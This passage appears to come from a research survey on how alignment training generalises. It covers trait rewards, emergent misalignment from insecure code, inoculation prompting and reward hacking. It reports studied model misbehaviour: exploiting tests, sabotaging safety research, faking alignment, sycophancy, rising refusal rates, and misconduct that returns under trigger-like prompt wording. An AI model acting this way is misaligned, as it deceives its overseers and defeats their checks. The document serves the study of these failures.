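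Reasons may still have played a part, because the model could write them itself. Criteria such as "state the residual risk plainly" reward an answer for explaining something. In one test, a user about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, asks only for calming films. The model with standard training lists some films. The model with trait training gives reasons for caution, warning that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and that having a parent nearby doesn't replace medical supervision. It also offers films for someone who already has a supervised plan. The study didn't compare rewards for good conduct alone with rewards for good conduct and an explanation, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed.

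### Improvement beyond the training subjects

The model with trait training did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 benchmarks that the researchers hadn't used for training. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The model did statistically significantly better on 30 benchmarks and significantly worse on three. The benchmarks included tests of deception, cheating, safety and health.

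To test how far the effect spread, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model without health or science conversations in the trait data. It still improved on health and mental health tests, by similar amounts. Another model got trait rewards only in health conversations and improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these tests used coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. As with Anthropic's advice set, the model couldn't have done this just by copying the conduct in its training data.

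In another control, the researchers kept the conversations from all 12 subject areas but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. This model didn't improve significantly on any of ten tests, while trait rewards produced a significant improvement on seven. The improvement therefore depended on which answers earned reward, not only on the content of the conversations. In OpenAI's experiment with documents, by contrast, stories of good and bad conduct often had the same effect, and the topic seemed to matter more than what the AIs did.

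Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many kinds of good conduct depend on a few shared tendencies, such as honesty, and that rewarding one kind therefore improves others. They looked for signs of this in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but weak. Shared tendencies would explain the broad improvement even if the model had not learned the designers' reasons, as would the view that training brings out one character in a model.

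Jagadeesh and colleagues also point out that the model had no earlier training on synthetic documents meant to produce the desired conduct. Stories like those in the other experiment therefore can't account for the improvement.

Part of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. To check whether refusals explained the results, the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused. Scores still rose on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average. But seven of the 20 tests measured traits from the training data, and on the other 13 the average rise was about 0.06. Scores barely changed on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's written reasoning. Refusing is sometimes the right response, but a model that refuses more hasn't necessarily become more honest when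 it does answer.

The model might also have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 benchmarks used data from real users, which should look less like tests. The model improved on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. The benefit therefore extends to real conversations, though it may be smaller there than the overall average.

### Harmful prompts and harmful training

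Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good conduct would last under pressure by starting each conversation with instructions telling the model to play a character, such as a medical adviser who gives misleading advice. The table shows average scores on five health and mental health tests, where higher is better.

| Character in the prompt | Standard training | With trait rewards |
|---|---|---|
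| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Source of harmful mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

Trait rewards made the model harder to push towards harmful answers. The careful character helped both models by about the same amount, so the model trained with trait rewards had not simply become less responsive to instructions. However, these tests covered only health and mental health, and health was one of the training subjects.

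The researchers then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. On three tests unrelated to health, a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points on average, while the model trained with trait rewards lost 0.10. On two health tests, the average losses were much closer, at about 0.33 and 0.26 respectively, so the trait rewards did little to stop the model from learning the bad advice itself.

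This comparison can't show that the trait rewards were responsible, because the other model had no reinforcement learning. Standard reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection. A fairer test would be to fine-tune the comparison model from the main experiment on the same bad advice.

### A value as described and as learned

If rewarding honesty in health conversations can reduce cheating in code, a developer would want to know in advance which values will change together. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written descriptions of values can predict this. It used 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unnecessary warnings and respecting a user's choices after raising concerns.

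They trained four open models, each on one value at a time, using two methods. In the first, the model learned from 4,000 pairs of answers in which one followed the value more closely. In the second, it learned from 5,000 questions with answers that followed the value. They then gave the models situations in which two values recommended different actions, and measured how training on one value, *v*₁, had changed the model's tendency to act on another, *v*₂:

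$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

Here *a* and *a′* are the scores for the second value before and after training, both between 0 and 1. If training on brevity raises a model's honesty score from 0.5 to 0.6, *G* is 0.2, because training has closed a fifth of the gap between 0.5 and 1. If the score falls to 0.4 instead, *G* is −0.2.

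The researchers compared descriptions using a text model that turns each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The similarity between descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with *G*, so it was almost useless for predicting which other values would shift. Comparing examples of behaviour that followed each value gave better predictions, even with the same text model.

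The best predictions came from *activations*, the numbers inside a language model as it processes text, and reached a correlation of 0.45. One method averages a model's activations for responses that follow a value, does the same for responses that oppose it, and uses the difference to represent the value. Comparing values by similarity could reach a correlation of at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect brevity differently from how training on brevity affects honesty.

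The models trained on examples that other models had selected or written to fit a description, not on the description itself. The low correlation shows that a description can be good enough for choosing examples and still be of little use for predicting what else a model will learn from them. It therefore doesn't show that explaining a value to a model is useless.

As with the large red box, the examples can share features that aren't in the description. Examples of confident answers without needless hedging may also be brisk and contain few warnings. A model trained on them might become less likely to raise a concern that the user hadn't asked about, even though the description doesn't mention concerns. Activations can reflect these extra features because they come from the model processing whole responses.

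The text model also processes the descriptions crudely, and a person or a stronger language model might predict more from them. Liu and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this when they measured how well different ways of grouping values brought together those with similar training effects. Groups based on the similarity of descriptions scored 0.95, groups that a language model formed using theories of human values scored 1.62, and groups based on activations scored 2.61.

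The relations between values were also fairly stable across models and training methods. Patterns of change had an average correlation of 0.76, so a developer might be able to use measurements from one model to plan the training of another.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. They inserted an answer that violated those values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and tested whether each version would still keep to its values. Versions trained on values with more similar activations tended to do so better, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with the similarity of the values' descriptions was 0.12 and not statistically significant. A developer choosing a list of traits to reward, like OpenAI's 15, could use activations to look for combinations that a model is likely to keep to under pressure, even if their descriptions have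 little in common.

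## The same bad examples under different instructions

The comparison proposed for Claude would keep the AI's action word for word and change only the reason given before it. In a similar experiment, researchers trained models on the same harmful answers and changed only what the user had asked for. The resulting models behaved differently from one another in unrelated conversations.

### Insecure code, with and without a reason

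Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned language models on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The user hasn't asked for a flaw, and the assistant doesn't mention it. The trained models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This was the first report of emergent misalignment, which OpenAI's researchers later tested with bad medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that after this training 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

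The original experiment had two controls.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Bad conduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The secure control shows that training on code does no harm in itself. But it changes the assistant's answers, so it can't show whether the harm came from the insecure code or from what the code suggested about its author. The educational control separates these explanations because it keeps the insecure answers and changes only the request.

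Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for teaching material explains the flawed code without malice by the assistant. Suppose someone reading the examples initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the programmer is malicious. A malicious programmer would include a flaw 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one would do so by accident 5% of the time. Seeing one unrequested flaw raises the reader's estimate to 67%. If a teacher had asked for the flaw, either programmer would supply it 90% of the time, and the estimate would stay at 10%. Nobody has shown that a language model makes this calculation, but it illustrates how the same answer can support different conclusions about character depending on the request.

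The control leaves open the possibility that the model learned to behave badly only after requests like the educational ones, because those requests also share a recognisable style.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025, two groups published versions of a training method called *inoculation prompting*. Developers often have training examples that teach something unwanted along with something useful. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction rather than as part of its own character.

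Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on harmless habits in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small Qwen model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with no examples of capitalised English. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered in capitalised English 35% or 75% of the time, depending on the test prompt. When it was trained without that instruction, it did so at most 2% of the time.

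The researchers then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained the insecure code, another showed an assistant exploiting the criteria used to judge its answers, and the third showed an assistant expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the instruction prevented most of the bad behavior on other kinds of tasks. The models still wrote insecure code after the researchers removed the instruction.

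In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the habit itself. Their main baseline was a model trained on unchanged prompts and told to behave well only at test time.

| Task | Unwanted habit in the training examples | Result of asking for it during training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code that passes only the test shown | All four instructions beat the baseline, and two produced more correct programs than the untrained model, although every example had cheated |
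| Scoring restaurant reviews | High scores whenever a review mentions ambience | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Checking a user's arithmetic | Agreeing with users, who are always right in training | Most instructions that presented the user as right reduced agreement with wrong answers, but instructions to praise the user did not |
| Replying to posts on Reddit | Insults | Four of five instructions led to less harassment than the baseline |

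Instructions unrelated to the habit, such as one to avoid a certain programming language, worked much worse. The arithmetic result may be the least secure. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a version of the task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts, the method rarely led a model to correct the user.

### Two explanations

Tan and colleagues attribute the method's effect to making the training answers less surprising. If the prompt already makes an answer likely, training on that answer puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. In one test, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers under the prompt "You are Alice", and Bob still spoke Spanish. When they skipped the first step, the same prompt failed and Bob spoke German. The prompt therefore worked because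 the model already associated Alice with German.

Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea as a formula:

$$b_{\text{after}} = b_0 + k\,(d - b_s)$$

Here *b*₀ is how often the untrained model shows the habit without the instruction, *b_s* is how often it does so with the instruction, and *d* is how often the training examples show it. The factor *k* measures how much of a change learned with the instruction carries over to prompts without it.

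Suppose a model cheats on 5% of programming tasks, and 90% of the training examples show cheating. With *k* = 1, ordinary training raises the model's cheating rate to 90%. If an instruction makes the untrained model cheat 80% of the time, training with that instruction adds only 10 points, so the model cheats on 15% of tasks without the instruction. If a weaker instruction makes the untrained model cheat only 20% of the time, training adds 70 points, and the model cheats on 75% of tasks without the instruction.

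The formula implies that developers can choose an instruction by testing it before training. Across four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction drew out a habit and how well it worked in training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The formula also predicts side effects. When Wichers and colleagues asked for playful answers during training, the model didn't learn playfulness, but it also didn't learn empathy, which they did want and which playful answers tend to include.

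In the main programming experiment, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet they still reduced cheating after training. This result fits the formula less well. The formula allows for it only if *k* was small, which would mean the model had tied cheating to the presence of the instruction.

The surprise explanation also differs from the idea that permission makes bad behaviour innocent. In the comments on a forum post about the second paper, *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project wrote that they had first expected the method to work by matching the instructions to the rewarded behaviour. They now thought it worked by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training didn't strengthen a cheating character. On that account, an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" could work even though, unlike a request for a class, it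 gives no innocent reason for the behaviour.

### Permission to exploit tests

In fine-tuning, a model learns from answers that someone else has chosen. In reinforcement learning, it can discover bad behaviour by itself, such as making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied it at Anthropic in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Their models learned to exploit tests in programming tasks, and the bad behaviour spread to sabotaging safety research, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to be aligned.

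The researchers then ran the same kind of training with a prompt that described exploiting the tests as acceptable. The models still exploited them, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment in other situations fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude.

The prompt had to be present while the model produced its own answers. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added it to recorded answers afterwards and fine-tuned a model on them, misaligned conduct remained, especially in agent tasks. Similarly, ordinary safety training after the exploitation removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agent tasks.

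Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with a Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and told it about ways to exploit the tests. Models that learned to exploit the tests ended up doing so nearly every time. Those trained without a permissive prompt became more misaligned in other situations, while those trained with one scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit tests. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from the prompt in the models it tested.

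Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model could learn the reason beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents arguing that exploiting tests helps developers find and fix weaknesses and is compatible with being aligned. The model adopted this view in conversation, defended it in debates and judged its own exploits more favourably. They then put it through the same reinforcement learning without a permissive prompt.

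| Preparation | Misalignment score after learning to exploit tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Documents that justify exploiting tests | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Each range covers several training runs, and higher scores are worse. A model can therefore state and defend a reason that doesn't limit what it learns from its own behaviour. Another set of documents linked exploiting tests to judging actions by their consequences, and it did make the model reason that way after it had learned to exploit tests, so documents can have an effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model picks up in pretraining.

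The experiment tested only one model, and more documents might have worked. The documents had also made the model behave worse in one test before reinforcement learning began. But the result is a reason for caution about the articles on Claude's constitution, because a model's answers about its values don't show how it will generalise from later training.

### When the behaviour returns

Inoculated models usually look well behaved in standard tests, which leave out the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues changed the test prompts to resemble it. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data had a near-zero rate of misaligned answers to the usual questions, but the average rate rose to 7.1% when the same questions were presented as a request for class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%, so the effect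 depends on the model.

The new prompt also stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. In training, the code was flawed because a teacher needed flawed code. Here the teacher needed no flaws, but the classroom wording still brought back misconduct.

Another experiment used a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same format as the training examples. It was then inoculated with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role play. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without that prompt, but did so nearly every time with it. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates of this claim, although it means the opposite.

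Tan and colleagues had found a similar case with a model trained on number lists written by another model that had been told to love owls. The training raised the rate at which the trained model named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about either loving or hating owls prevented the increase. A prompt about loving birds did not, so the word "owl" seemed to matter more than the attitude.

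Sometimes the prompt doesn't need to be relevant. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained models under fixed but irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus, and found that some of these prompts kept habits from appearing later. The models had apparently learned the habits only for conversations that began the same way. When they used thousands of rephrasings of an inoculation prompt instead of a single wording, the wanted habit usually carried over better, but the unwanted one often returned too. Their models were fairly weak, each result came from a single training run, and irrelevant prompts had no such effect in one of the language experiments.

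The effect of inoculation also depends on who wrote the training answers and whether they include reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give false answers to trivia questions. When they restored the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With self-written answers, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer caused misconduct. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning behind each false answer lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. That reasoning often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, so it may have worked as a longer version of the instruction. These results could help explain why permission worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models wrote both the reasoning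 and the answers.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, accept that the behaviour stays in the model and try to make it harder to reach. They replace the English instruction with an artificial word, added as a new token, and remove that token before anyone uses the model, so ordinary users can't type the cue. Their analysis of the model's activations indicates that this hides the harmful behaviour rather than deleting it. The method worked on reward hacking but failed on sycophancy and harassment.

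### A reason or a trigger

Evidence that the instruction acts as a trigger comes mainly from tests after training, where opposite prompts can bring the behaviour back, while evidence that its meaning matters comes mainly from training itself. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about writing code with subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but an almost identical placebo that didn't mention errors did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found, in three models, that prompts asking for the bad behaviour worked better than placebos, and that a strong inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.3% or less.

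O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested the role of meaning directly. They invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and trained a model on documents about AIs that misbehave in this mode for safety research and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a prompt that placed it in the mode. Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. The prompt didn't help without the documents, so the benefit depended on the meaning they had given it. But prompts similar in meaning to the training prompt made the model behave worse again, even when they didn't contain the token. The benefit also did not reliably carry over to a smaller and a larger model.

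The results with placebos and opposite prompts suggest that a model may use the meaning of a prompt while it learns, and later respond mostly to the wording. But using the meaning doesn't amount to understanding the reason for the request. Someone who wrote flawed code because a teacher needed it would write sound code for everyone else. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the educational data wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without any explanation. The request had affected what the models learned about how to behave in general, but it hadn't taught them when flawed code was appropriate.

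An experiment to test whether an instruction acts as a reason or only as a trigger would have to vary purpose and wording independently. Researchers could train two groups of models on the same insecure code. In the first group's prompts, teachers would ask for insecure code to show their students, in thousands of different wordings. The second group's prompts would be just as varied and use the same vocabulary, but the teachers would ask for secure code. If both groups behaved well on other tasks, the classroom wording would be enough to contain the misconduct, whereas if only the first group did, the purpose would matter.

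The researchers would then test the first group in three ways:

- Give it an ordinary programming task. A model that had learned the reason would write secure code.
- Ask it unrelated questions in classroom language, while stating that the class needs accurate answers. Misconduct here would point to a trigger.
- Ask for flawed code for a new legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner, in words that never came up in training. A model that had learned the reason would supply the code and behave well in the rest of the conversation.

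The results from the educational data already count against the reason on the first two tests, though they came from separate studies and the second effect was small in GPT-4o. The third test is weaker evidence by itself, because a model that just follows instructions might pass it.

Different training data might bring the two closer together. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside a small share of examples that showed only the wanted behaviour. They paired these examples with varied prompts, including direct negations of the inoculation prompt, and repeated them until the examples made up a quarter of the training. The model could no longer rely on words shared with the inoculation prompt, because some prompts with those words now came with good answers. Across six pairs of habits, the models kept more of the wanted behaviour than with ordinary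 inoculation, and the unwanted behaviour returned less often, even under kinds of prompt left out of the training. The unwanted behaviour still returned more often than in models trained only on clean examples.
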